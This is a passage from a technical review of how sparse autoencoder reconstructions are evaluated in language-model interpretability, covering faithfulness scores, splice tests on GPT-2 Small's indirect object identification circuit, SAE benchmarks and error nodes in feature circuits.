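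A feature circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 even when the SAE's reconstruction is useless, because the circuit may include error terms. To test the reconstruction, the researcher has to exclude them all. When Marks and colleagues excluded the error terms in the residual stream, performance on subject-verb agreement fell sharply.

If a circuit contains all the features of a single SAE but not its error term, faithfulness resembles sufficiency and completeness resembles one minus necessity. They differ in a detail that can matter. The error term is outside the circuit, so it is set to its average value and the later layers receive $\hat a + \mathbb{E}[e]$, whereas a plain splice gives them only $\hat a$.

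### When the average hides wrong answers

All of these scores use averages over prompts, so large gains on some prompts can offset failures on others. Here is an invented case with four prompts. The last column gives the KL divergence between the original and spliced models, computed over only the two names.

| Prompt | Original logit difference | Spliced logit difference | Right name still ahead? | KL (nats) |
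|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | yes | 0.04 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | yes | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | no | 1.07 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | no | 0.83 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

Sufficiency is still 2.5/3.0 = 0.83, although accuracy has fallen from 100 percent to 50. The splice made the model more confident on two prompts and wrong on the other two. The problem is visible in the standard deviation of the logit difference, which rises from 0.7 to 3.6.

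A score above 1 can hide the same failure. If the first two logit differences had risen to 9 and 7, the average would be 3.5 and sufficiency 1.17, but half of the answers would still be wrong. Even when no answer changes, a score well above 1 means that the spliced model behaves differently from the original. For example, an SAE could raise the logit difference by losing the output of the IOI circuit's negative name-mover heads, which are part of the original mechanism.

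Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary scores for circuits. They compute faithfulness $f$ at ten circuit sizes and estimate two areas, where $k$ is the fraction of the model's connections in the circuit:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) increases with any gain in performance, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises a faithfulness of 1.5 as much as one of 0.5. If faithfulness were 1.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0.5 over the other half, CPR would be 1.0, which looks perfect, but CMD would be 0.5 instead of the ideal 0. However, each value of $f$ is already an average over prompts, so CMD only prevents cancellation between circuit sizes and would not reveal the two wrong answers in the table.

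Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a few prompts with very large logit differences could dominate their averages. They found that the values were close to their mean, so the table illustrates a possible problem with the score rather than describing their results. However, a reader can't tell from sufficiency alone whether a few prompts dominate an average.

A report on task fidelity should therefore include three more figures. The first is accuracy on the same prompts before and after the splice, with the number of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, since a model can keep its accuracy while getting different prompts right. The second is the spread of the logit difference, or its value on the worst tenth of prompts. The third is the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary on the task's prompts, which also captures probability that moves from both names to some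 other word.

### Changing the ablation or the template

The score also depends on how the researcher removes parts of the model. Wang and colleagues got 87 percent for the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tests the same circuit with other reasonable methods of removal.

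| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test distinguishes token positions |
| Insert activations from another prompt instead of averages | lower, though clearly so only when ablating whole heads |
| Ablate the components outside the circuit at every token position | lower |
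| Compute the averages from more prompts | higher |
| Use BAB prompts instead of ABB prompts | higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | higher |

The circuit and the language model were the same throughout. The researchers note that a score above 100 percent or below 0 would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

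The order of averaging also matters in the four-prompt example, but in the opposite direction. Dividing the averages gives 0.83, while averaging the four ratios gives 0.65. Individual ratios also become enormous when the original logit difference is close to zero, which may explain why some IOI prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without such outliers, the middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

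Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree because they remove different information. The same paper illustrates this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the model carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation deletes the positions and breaks the model, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. If the activation is instead replaced with one from another input, nothing changes, so the connection doesn't count. Either answer can be right, depending on whether the task includes working out the positions.

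An SAE's error term raises the same issue. Suppose the reconstruction omits a direction that represents "a name comes next" and is equally strong on every IOI prompt. A plain splice loses this information, so the model may continue with "the". Adding back the average error over IOI prompts restores the information, and the model does better. The logit difference between Mary and John might be the same in both cases.

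The plain splice is the fairer test of whether an SAE can stand in for the original activations, because adding back the average error over IOI prompts requires already knowing that the prompt is an IOI prompt. Adding it back is still useful for diagnosis, since it separates the loss of information about these particular names from the loss of information common to the whole task.

### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

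A task score would be easier to interpret if each task used its own fixed set of features, because a researcher could then check whether the SAE had captured that set. Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether tasks have such sets, using IOI, addition, Boolean logic and three multiple-choice tasks. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated every unit's effect on the answer and kept the top 10 percent of units. The units kept for at least half of the prompts became the task's circuit. They then zero-ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts.

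With attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, circuits were consistent across prompts but barely specific to their tasks. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 89 percent of an individual prompt's list under one estimation method and 78 percent under the other, but the specificity gaps mentioned earlier were only 0.7 and 5.4 points. With single MLP neurons as the units, the task's circuit covered only about 4 percent of a prompt's list, yet ablating it reduced accuracy on its own task by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit did.

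Replacing zero ablation with mean ablation didn't change these conclusions. The gaps for heads and blocks rose to 1.6 and 6.9 points, and the gaps for neurons rose to 31 and 36. The choice of ablation can change individual scores a lot without always changing how they compare.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE features in Google's Gemma-2-2B, using a public set of SAEs with 16,000 features for each of the model's 26 layers. The first estimation method gave these averages:

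| Unit | Share of a prompt's list in the task's circuit | Extra loss on own task (% of original accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91 to 100% | −0.2 |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7 |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3 |

SAE features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, with most of the improvement in consistency coming from addition. Their main advantage was that feature circuits had about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits.

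Ablating all 256 features in the IOI circuit left accuracy at 100 percent. But when the researchers ablated each prompt's own top 10 percent of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, an SAE could have good features for some names and poor ones for others. A short list of "IOI features" would not reveal this, so a test of a spliced SAE would need to use many different names.

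Li and Subramani kept the error term and held it fixed during the ablations, so these are not scores for a spliced model. On their task prompts, the error term's share of the variance ranged from 6 percent at the first layer to 53 percent at layer 22. The 100 percent accuracy on IOI therefore does not measure how well Gemma-2-2B would do with the reconstructions alone.

### What SAEBench and MIB measure

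Neither of the main public benchmarks reports how well a model performs a task with the plain SAE reconstruction spliced in. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. One of these, loss recovered, uses a plain splice with zero ablation as the baseline, but it averages over ordinary text instead of scoring a task.

Two other SAEBench measures run the language model on features that the researcher has edited. RAVEL transfers feature strengths from one prompt to another, such as from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The unlearning measure sets biology-related features to negative values and tests whether the model gets worse at biology questions but not at other subjects. Both measure task behaviour, but only in an edited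 model, and an SAE could allow precise edits and still lose information that the unedited model uses.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) both train simple classifiers, called probes, and measure how the probes' accuracy changes when the researcher sets selected features to zero. Neither runs the rest of the language model. The remaining three measures concern how well individual features match recognisable concepts.

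MIB comes closer because it has prompts, correct answers and alternative versions of each prompt for IOI, arithmetic and two multiple-choice tasks. One of its two tracks uses the areas described above to score circuits, whose nodes are typically heads and MLP blocks. SAEs belong to the other track, where entrants submit a way of turning activations into features and a location in the model (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). The benchmark then changes one concept in those features and checks whether the model's output changes as expected. SAE features did no better in this track than the raw dimensions of the activation vector, and the best method learns its directions from labelled examples.

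That result concerns isolating a concept, which is a different problem from preserving a task. An SAE might reconstruct the position of the repeated name perfectly but spread it over 50 features, which would make it hard to edit. Turning MIB's IOI prompts into a splice test would take little extra work, because MIB's models include GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, which both have public SAEs.

### How reliable SAE benchmarks are

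Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench measures, including sae-probes, a newer version of an existing measure. He first ran each measure five times on the same SAE from Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. Scores from sae-probes varied by 0.2 percent. TPP scores with 50 features set to zero averaged 0.094 and varied by 23 percent. With that much variation, one run per SAE can reliably separate two SAEs only if their TPP scores differ by at least 0.083, which is almost as large as the average score itself.

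Chanin then followed four SAEs through training and found that, with 500 features set to zero, TPP and SCR scores both got worse as training went on. In a third test, he used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features so that he could calculate the true quality of each of 35 SAEs. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with true quality on concepts the SAEs could be expected to represent. TPP's correlation was essentially zero at its usual setting of ten features. SCR's was 0.65 at ten features but −0.64 at 500, and even at ten, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. He recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

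Small differences between SAEs were hard to detect with almost any measure. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly not due to chance, and four of those seven were basic reconstruction measures. This may help explain why developers continue to rely on reconstruction scores, which are at least repeatable, though Chanin points out that a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing.

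The audit doesn't cover spliced task scores because SAEBench has none, but these scores could vary between training runs in the same way. Comparing one SAE of each type therefore gives weak evidence that one training method preserves IOI better than another, however many prompts the researcher uses.

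## Indirect object identification with SAEs spliced into the model

SAEs trained on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts mostly preserve GPT-2 Small's performance on the task when spliced into the circuit. SAEs trained on ordinary text preserve it at some layers and damage it at others, and their average scores on text don't predict which layers will be damaged. The main evidence comes from two sets of splicing experiments on that model. An earlier experiment tested SAE features on IOI by editing them in a different model.

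### Editing one name into another

In the Pythia-410M experiment described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues edited feature strengths to move the model's output for one indirect object toward its output for another. They used an automated circuit discovery algorithm to rank the features on 50 IOI examples, so that changing each additional feature usually brought the output closer to the target. They then changed the first $k$ features in the ranking and measured the KL divergence between the edited model's output and its output on the target prompt.

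At layer 11, SAE features had an advantage over principal components whether the edit was measured by its total size or by the number of features changed. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

The experiment also gave an early hint that the error term matters. If the researchers change every feature, the edited activation is

$$a' = a + (\hat a_{\text{target}} - \hat a) = \hat a_{\text{target}} + e$$

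which is the target prompt's reconstruction plus the original prompt's error term. The two prompts differ only in the name, so if the error terms contained nothing about the name, KL should fall almost to zero. In fact it levelled off above zero, and it levelled off higher for SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, which reconstruct less accurately. Some information about the name was therefore probably in the error term, where the edit couldn't change it.

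### A supervised dictionary as a ceiling

If a splice damages IOI, the SAE may be poor, or it may be impossible for any short sum of directions to replace the activations at that point in the model. To tell these apart, Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary by hand, using what they already knew about the task. They described each prompt by three attributes, which are the IO name, the S name and the order of the names (ABB or BAB). For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activations over the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. The vector for Mary as the indirect object, for example, is

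$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The reconstruction for the prompt about Mary and John is then

$$\hat a = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{ABB}}$$

As an invented example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the average activation is (2, 1) over all prompts, (3, 1) over prompts where Mary is the indirect object, (2, 2) over prompts where John is the subject, and (1.5, 1) over ABB prompts. Subtracting the overall average from each of the other three gives the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0). Adding these vectors to the overall average gives a reconstruction of (2.5, 2).

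The researchers used 20,000 prompts to compute these vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, and another 5,000 to check them. The result has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, a constant plus a few directions, but it uses labels that an SAE doesn't have. It also discards the place, the object and everything else that varies between prompts.

GPT-2 Small can still do IOI when these three-vector reconstructions replace its activations, and it does badly when only the reconstruction error is left. Three vectors are therefore enough at these points in the circuit. If the model fails at the task with an SAE's reconstructions there instead, the cause is the directions or strengths the SAE learned, because a short sum of other directions would have worked.

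The vectors also fit what Wang and colleagues had found about the circuit. Each attention score can be split into contributions from pairs of vectors, one in the query and one in the key. In name-mover head 10.0, nearly all pairs contributed almost nothing, except those that matched the same attribute in query and key. Unexpectedly, one of these matches showed that the head reduces its attention to both the correct and the wrong name, and relies on their order to tell them apart. The other two name-movers, 9.6 and 9.9, don't suppress the correct name in this way.

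The supervised dictionary is only a loose ceiling on SAE performance. Its vectors have a fixed strength, whereas an SAE can vary the strength of a feature, so an SAE could in principle do better. The dictionary's performance also depends on choosing suitable attributes. When the researchers described prompts by their first, second and third names, the approximation was poor, even though those three names determine the same facts, because a sum of one vector per name has no term for whether two of the names match.

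### Sufficiency and necessity at each stage

Makelov and colleagues then spliced reconstructions into the circuit at six stages, from detecting the repeated name to outputting the answer.

| Activations replaced | Token position | Main information they carry |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads | S2 | the repeated name and the order |
| Values of S-inhibition heads | S2 | the repeated name and the order |
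| Outputs of S-inhibition heads | END | the repeated name and the order |
| Queries of name-mover and backup heads | END | the repeated name and the order |
| Queries and keys of the same heads | END and the two names | the above, plus each name at its own position |
| Outputs of name-mover and backup heads | END | the indirect object |

Task SAEs with the ordinary L1 penalty scored well on both sufficiency and necessity, while full-distribution SAEs with the same penalty did not.

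Most of the task SAEs recovered more than 80 percent of the logit difference, measured against mean ablation, with fewer than 25 active features. In a later set of training runs, SAEs trained with the weakest sparsity penalty recovered close to 100 percent with about 20 to 30 active features. The SAEs still approximated a few sites poorly.

The researchers think the task SAEs did better because their training data fit the task. That probably explains part of the difference, but the two kinds of SAE also differed in quality and in how the researchers selected them. The full-distribution SAEs were often weak even on ordinary text. Most recovered between 0.4 and 0.9 of the loss against mean ablation, with 2 to 12 active features. Between 20 and 90 percent of their 8,192 features were dead, meaning they almost never activated. An SAE that recovers only 0.4 of the loss would probably damage many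 tasks, even if it were not especially weak on rare ones.

The researchers chose the penalty and stopping point for the task SAEs partly by how much of the IOI logit difference each SAE recovered, but tuned the full-distribution SAEs on text measures alone. The gap between the two groups therefore probably overstates the effect of the training data.

Comparing the full-distribution SAEs with each other avoids this problem. Those with fewer active features generally did better on the IOI tests, even when they recovered less of the loss on web text, so choosing an SAE by loss recovered would often have meant choosing a worse one for IOI. Makelov and colleagues give no correlation or count for this pattern, so it's hard to know how strong it is.

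### Features for one name but not the other

Even a task SAE can have good features for one part of a mechanism and almost none for another. The queries of head 10.0 carry both names, and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs of several sizes on these queries. They counted a name as found if some feature matched it with an F1 score of at least 0.5. F1 combines the share of the feature's activations that fall on the name's prompts with the share of those prompts on which the feature activates.

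At the penalty that worked best, the SAEs had a matching feature for 81 to 85 percent of indirect objects but for only 5 to 10 percent of subjects. Making the SAE eight times larger hardly changed this. The supervised vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects, which suggested that the stronger signal was crowding out the weaker one. To test this, the researchers subtracted part of the indirect-object signal from the activations and retrained the SAEs. The number of subjects with a matching feature rose as they subtracted more of the signal.

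These SAEs were trained only on IOI prompts, so a shortage of relevant training data can't explain the missing features. The reconstruction may still have preserved the subject's name, because several less specific features could represent it together. The researchers found that SAEs in the circuit often seemed to represent names through features that each respond to a small group of names.

### Changing one attribute at a time

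Makelov and colleagues also tested whether features allow precise control. With the supervised dictionary, changing the indirect object from Mary to Anna means subtracting Mary's vector from the activation and adding Anna's. An SAE has no labelled feature for either name, so they searched for the features to remove and add that would bring the activation closest to the one from a real prompt about Anna. They counted an edit as accurate if the model predicted the same next token as it did with that real activation inserted.

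Some useless SAEs would score well on accuracy alone. For example, an SAE could have about 100,000 features, one for each combination of two names and their order. Swapping its single active feature could give perfect accuracy, but it would replace the whole activation rather than just the name. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The main comparison allowed an edit to remove one feature and add one, as a supervised edit does. L1 task SAEs were much worse than the supervised dictionary, and allowing more changes helped only slightly. At that point, it seemed that an SAE could preserve IOI well and still be a poor tool for controlling it.

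This conclusion changed when the researchers tried newer SAE designs. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is, came much closer to the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs with three active features did better still. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, points out that the earlier evaluation was exploratory and did not optimize the performance of each type of SAE. With a simple rule for choosing SAEs, TopK could almost match the supervised features. The first results therefore mostly reflected how the SAEs were designed and selected rather than a limit on what SAEs can do.

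The improvement applies to SAEs trained on IOI prompts. Full-distribution L1 SAEs were even worse at editing than L1 task SAEs, and the study includes no IOI editing results for full-distribution TopK SAEs. It does test them on a different task, in a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt mentions an animal and a sport that a child loves, and ends with "So [name] really loved both". Editing two to eight features could not reproduce the full effect of a supervised edit, although the SAEs explained the activations' variance well.

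Task SAEs also did well on another task, in which GPT-2 Small should continue a prompt of the form "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17" with a later year. After the researchers swapped just two features in L1 task SAEs, the model's prediction matched the one from the real activation 90 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent without any edit.

These edits, like those in Pythia-410M, leave the error term in place, so a TopK SAE with three active features could score well here and still do badly when spliced into the model.

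### One attention layer at a time

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* compares layers in the most detail. Its SAEs reconstruct the outputs of all 12 heads in a layer together, whereas Makelov and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the parts of individual heads. Its SAEs are also larger, with more than 44,000 features at layer 5. The researchers spliced in one SAE at a time and measured the average logit difference and KL divergence on IOI prompts. For comparison, they mean-ablated each layer's attention output using prompts with three different names.

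The table sets the IOI results beside the scores on ordinary text.

| Layer | Active features | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | IOI logit difference after the splice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | clearly lower |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | about the same |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | about the same |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | about the same |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | about the same |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | about the same |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | about the same |
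| 7 | 19 | 83% | clearly lower |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | clearly lower |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | higher, with high KL |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | higher, with high KL |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | higher, with high KL |

Loss recovered does not distinguish the layers where the splice preserved the logit difference from those where it didn't. It averages 84.5 percent over layers 1 to 6, where the logit difference was preserved, and 85.8 percent over the other six. The layer 0 SAE has by far the highest score, but it damaged IOI performance. Its score may be partly due to the zero-ablation baseline, if zeroing the attention output at layer 0 raises the loss enormously.

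At layers 9 to 11, the logit difference went up, but KL divergence was high, so the researchers concluded that the splice was probably breaking something. They suspect that the late SAEs lack features for the negative name-mover heads but did not test this.

Some of the successes are stronger evidence than others. Layer 1 contains none of the circuit's heads, so even a poor reconstruction there might leave IOI intact. Layers 5 and 6 are a harder test because together they contain all four induction heads.

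The researchers also spliced SAEs into several layers in the same run, grouping the layers by the class of head they contain. They applied the SAEs in order, so each one read activations that earlier splices had already changed.

| Class of head | Layers spliced | Do the reconstructions preserve IOI? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | no |
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | yes |
| Induction | 5, 6 | yes |
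| S-inhibition | 7, 8 | no |
| Name-mover and negative name-mover | 9, 10, 11 | no |

Layer 3 was harmless on its own, so layer 0 probably caused the first group's failure. Because three of the five groups failed, the researchers could not trace the whole IOI circuit using only features.

They hypothesise that the middle layers use general features, such as one for any repeated token, while the late layers need a separate feature for each name. These name features would be numerous and each rare in training text, and so harder to learn. This is plausible for the name-movers but less convincing for the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, because Wang and colleagues found that those heads depend mostly on the position of the repeated name and very little on the name itself.

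The success at the induction layers also qualifies the negative result of Makelov and colleagues, because it shows that an SAE trained on ordinary text doesn't always damage IOI, even at an important stage of the circuit. The SAEs in the two studies differed in size, tuning and whether they read one head or a whole layer, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Both studies used L1 SAEs for their splice tests, so they don't show how well a TopK SAE trained on ordinary text would preserve IOI.

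### The word "and"

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the splice results to decide which SAEs to trust. Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit depends on the position of the repeated name, but they had not found how the model represents that position. The paper investigates this using the SAEs from the layers that passed the splice test.

The researchers began with layer 5, where they kept the error term and zeroed one feature at a time at the second occurrence of the repeated name. Hundreds of features activated there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed. Zeroing the error term had little effect compared with zeroing these features, which agrees with the splice result for this layer.

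All three features respond to repeated words that appeared earlier next to "and". Two of them matter for BAB prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", where the first "John" comes before "and". The third matters for ABB prompts, where the first "John" comes after "and". The researchers found similar features at layers 3 and 6. This suggested that the model records which side of "and" John was on, rather than whether he was the first or second name or how far back he was mentioned.

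They then tested the idea without any SAE. They ran GPT-2 Small on altered prompts, saved the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name, and inserted them into runs on the original prompts. One set had different names and extra text at the beginning and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. It preserved only whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". With this set, the model retained 93 percent of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing these outputs counts as 0.

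In another set, the researchers changed nothing except "and", which became "alongside". The model then retained only about 43 percent. Results for other replacements varied:

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference retained |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

The word "and" therefore matters more than three large changes to the prompt combined. The researchers go slightly further and propose that the only positional signal is which side of "and" a name is on. The evidence for that is weaker, since 29 to 68 percent of the logit difference remains without "and". Some of this could come from the repeated name, which these prompts leave unchanged. The high figure for "plus" also suggests that the model treats some other connecting words partly like "and".

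The features also helped explain the next step in the circuit. The researchers examined how features from layer 5, carried by S-inhibition head 8.6, affect the attention of name-mover head 9.9 to the second name in the sentence. They used Bloom's SAEs to decompose the residual stream at that name. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of features accounted for 62 percent of the variance in this part of the attention score, and all the pairs involving an error term accounted for about 15 percent.

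These features reduce attention to the second name in ABB prompts, where it is the wrong answer, and increase it in BAB prompts, where it is the right one. So on half the prompts, the S-inhibition heads work partly by directing attention to the correct name, not only by reducing attention to the repeated name.

### Predicting failures from features

Two studies from 2026 also use SAEs on IOI, but both keep the error term, so they do not repeat the splice test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used SAE features to look for the cause of GPT-2 Small's own mistakes, most of which involved "the keys". They averaged the activation of each feature in Bloom's layer 8 SAE over the last three tokens of each prompt, and found 146 features whose averages differed significantly between failed and successful prompts.

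The feature with the largest difference had an average strength of 10.3 on failures and 0.2 on successes. Its automatic label concerns cryptographic keys. This suggested that the model might fail because it confuses door keys with encryption keys.

Further tests did not support this explanation. When the researchers subtracted the feature from the residual stream at every position, accuracy on the 45 prompts about keys fell from 6.7 percent to 4.4 percent, a difference of one prompt, when the explanation implied it should rise. They also repeated the study with five different random sets of prompts. The failure rate for keys was between 75 and 93 percent in every set, but this feature ranked first in only one. Without the prompts about keys, only five features differed significantly.

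The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict failure and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random failed prompt above a random successful one. A classifier using all the SAE's features scored 0.933, and one using the raw residual stream scored 0.929. The features thus retain nearly all the information that a linear classifier can use to predict failure. But on these prompts that information is largely whether the object was "the keys", which is much easier to preserve than the identity and position of two names. The classifier is also trained on the features, whereas the later layers of a spliced model have fixed weights and cannot adapt to the reconstruction.

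Because the choice of object matters so much, splice results on IOI would be easier to interpret if researchers broke them down by object.

### Whether feature effects add up

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) studied what happens when several features change at once. Suppose the logit difference is 3, and removing either of two features reduces it to 2. If their effects add up, removing both should reduce it to 1. If the second feature only matters when the first is present, removing both will still leave it at 2.

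For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position, removed random subsets of them and recorded the logit difference. They then fitted a simple sum to 256 of these subsets:

$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Here $g(S)$ is the logit difference when the features in $S$ remain, and each $\theta_i$ is the separate effect of one feature. They tested the sum on another 128 subsets. The SAE additivity residual (SAR) is the share of the variation that the sum does not explain.

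On IOI, the sum of the features' separate effects was usually close to their combined effect. At the main layers tested in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the sum explained roughly 96 to 98 percent of the variation for a typical prompt. It was less accurate at early layers, where more of the model's computation is still to come. In Gemma-3 4B, for example, SAR was 0.23 at layer 9 and 0.07 at layer 29. Adding terms for pairs of features improved the predictions in all three models.

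The researchers then compared six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B to see whether better reconstruction goes with more predictable combined effects. Across 1,800 measurements on IOI, they correlated the reconstruction error on each prompt with how often the sum predicted the wrong direction of change in the logit difference, and with how far the subset it ranked highest fell short of the best one. Both correlations were close to zero (−0.01 and 0.03), compared with 0.40 and 0.20 for SAR. Results for copying names and for subject-verb agreement were similar.

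Some of SAR's advantage is built in, because SAR and both kinds of mistake come from the same fitted sum and the same test subsets. The near-zero correlations for reconstruction error don't have this problem. They are good evidence that an SAE with a small reconstruction error can still have features whose combined effects are hard to predict.

Ma and colleagues deliberately held the error term fixed, so restoring all 16 features always restored the original activation exactly. They considered rebuilding the activation from the selected features alone, but rejected this because the starting point would then be the reconstruction's behaviour rather than the original model's. Their design prevents a large error term from directly harming the model's answer, which is the harm that a splice test measures, so their results are not evidence that reconstruction error is harmless in a splice.

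## Removing error terms at many layers

Most of the IOI experiments removed the error term at one layer or a few neighbouring ones. Explaining a whole task in terms of features requires SAEs at many layers, and the damage from removing their error terms can build up across layers. The best evidence comes from subject-verb agreement, a simple task in which the model chooses between forms such as "is" and "are". Performance collapses when SAEs are used throughout the model without error terms.

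### How errors accumulate

An SAE at one layer shows which features are present there, but not how the model computed them or uses them later. The IOI circuit, for example, runs from layer 0 to layer 11, and a version of it made only of features would need SAEs at every stage to let a researcher trace each feature back to earlier ones.

Marks and colleagues use three SAEs per layer. That makes 18 for the six layers of Pythia-70M, plus one for the embeddings, and 78 for the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B.

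Suppose that each splice preserves 95 percent of the logit difference that the previous splices left. With one SAE at each of 12 layers, the share that survives is

$$0.95^{12} = 0.54$$

A loss of 5 percent per layer would look minor in a test of any single SAE, but together the 12 splices remove almost half of the logit difference. The same calculation for other numbers of SAEs gives:

| SAEs spliced in | Logit difference left if each keeps 95% | What each must keep to leave 90% |
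|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 97.4% |
| 12 | 54% | 99.1% |
| 18 | 40% | 99.4% |
| 78 | 2% | 99.9% |

Real errors can compound less than this because they overlap. If two neighbouring SAEs both lack a feature for "Mary", the first splice removes the name, so the second can't remove it again. Either splice alone might halve the logit difference, and both together would still only halve it. Splices at attention and MLP outputs also leave the rest of the residual stream intact, so some information can bypass them. Later components may also compensate, as the backup name-mover heads do in IOI.

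Errors can also compound more than multiplying the results of the individual splices would predict. Suppose the model has two routes to the answer, and either is enough. A splice that breaks either route alone does no harm, but splices that together break both destroy the answer. Researchers also usually train each SAE on activations from the original model, so after the first splice, the next SAE receives inputs unlike those it was trained on and may reconstruct them less accurately. And if an attention head needs some minimum signal to pick the right word, several small losses can push the signal below that minimum.

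The IOI results by head class don't show which effect is stronger. Three of the five groups of layers failed, but each of those contained at least one layer where a single splice already changed the model's behaviour.

### Error nodes

Marks and colleagues avoid the accumulation of error by keeping every error term as a node in the graph, so the model computes exactly what it did before, even with 78 SAEs inserted.

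They then estimate how much each node matters. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every node, so they use a linear approximation called attribution patching:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m \big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot \big(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

The gradient is how quickly the output measure $m$ changes with the node's value, and the term in brackets is the difference in that value between two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". If a feature has strength 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, and the gradient is 0.4, its estimated effect is 0.8. In the early layers, where a straight line fits poorly, a more accurate version averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. The circuit consists of the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold.

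A feature's value is a single number, and the researcher can work out what the feature represents from the texts that activate it. An error node is a vector, with 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, and it can point in a different direction on every input, but the formula still gives it one score. A high score means that something in the error at that layer and token position affects the answer, but it does not identify what that is.

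Error nodes also distort comparisons of circuit size. If an SAE returned the same vector for every input, its error term would carry all the information, so a circuit with a single error node per token position could be perfectly faithful and explain nothing. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, points out that this creates a bad incentive, because a worse SAE can produce a smaller circuit at the same faithfulness. The share of the total effect that passes through error nodes is a better guide. Marks and colleagues noticed that this share was generally smaller for better SAEs.

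### Subject-verb agreement with and without error nodes

Marks and colleagues tested four sentence types. The subject is in italics, and the model must choose the verb form that agrees with it:

- simple: "The *parents*" (are/is)
- within a relative clause: "The athlete that the *managers*" (like/likes)
- across a relative clause: "The *athlete* that the managers like" (does/do)
- across a prepositional phrase: "The *secretaries* near the cars" (have/has)

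They built the circuits on one set of sentence pairs and measured faithfulness on another. They evaluated only the last two thirds of each circuit because early layers mostly process specific words, and the test sentences contain different ones. They set removed nodes to their average values, which makes the test gentler than a plain splice.

| What the circuit may contain | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
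|---|---|---|
| Features and all error nodes | about 100 nodes explain most of the performance | about 500 nodes explain most of the performance |
| Features and residual-stream error nodes | some loss of performance | some loss of performance |
| Features only | severe disruption and a lower maximum | severe disruption and a lower maximum |
| Neurons, which have no error nodes | about 1,500 explain half | about 50,000 explain half |

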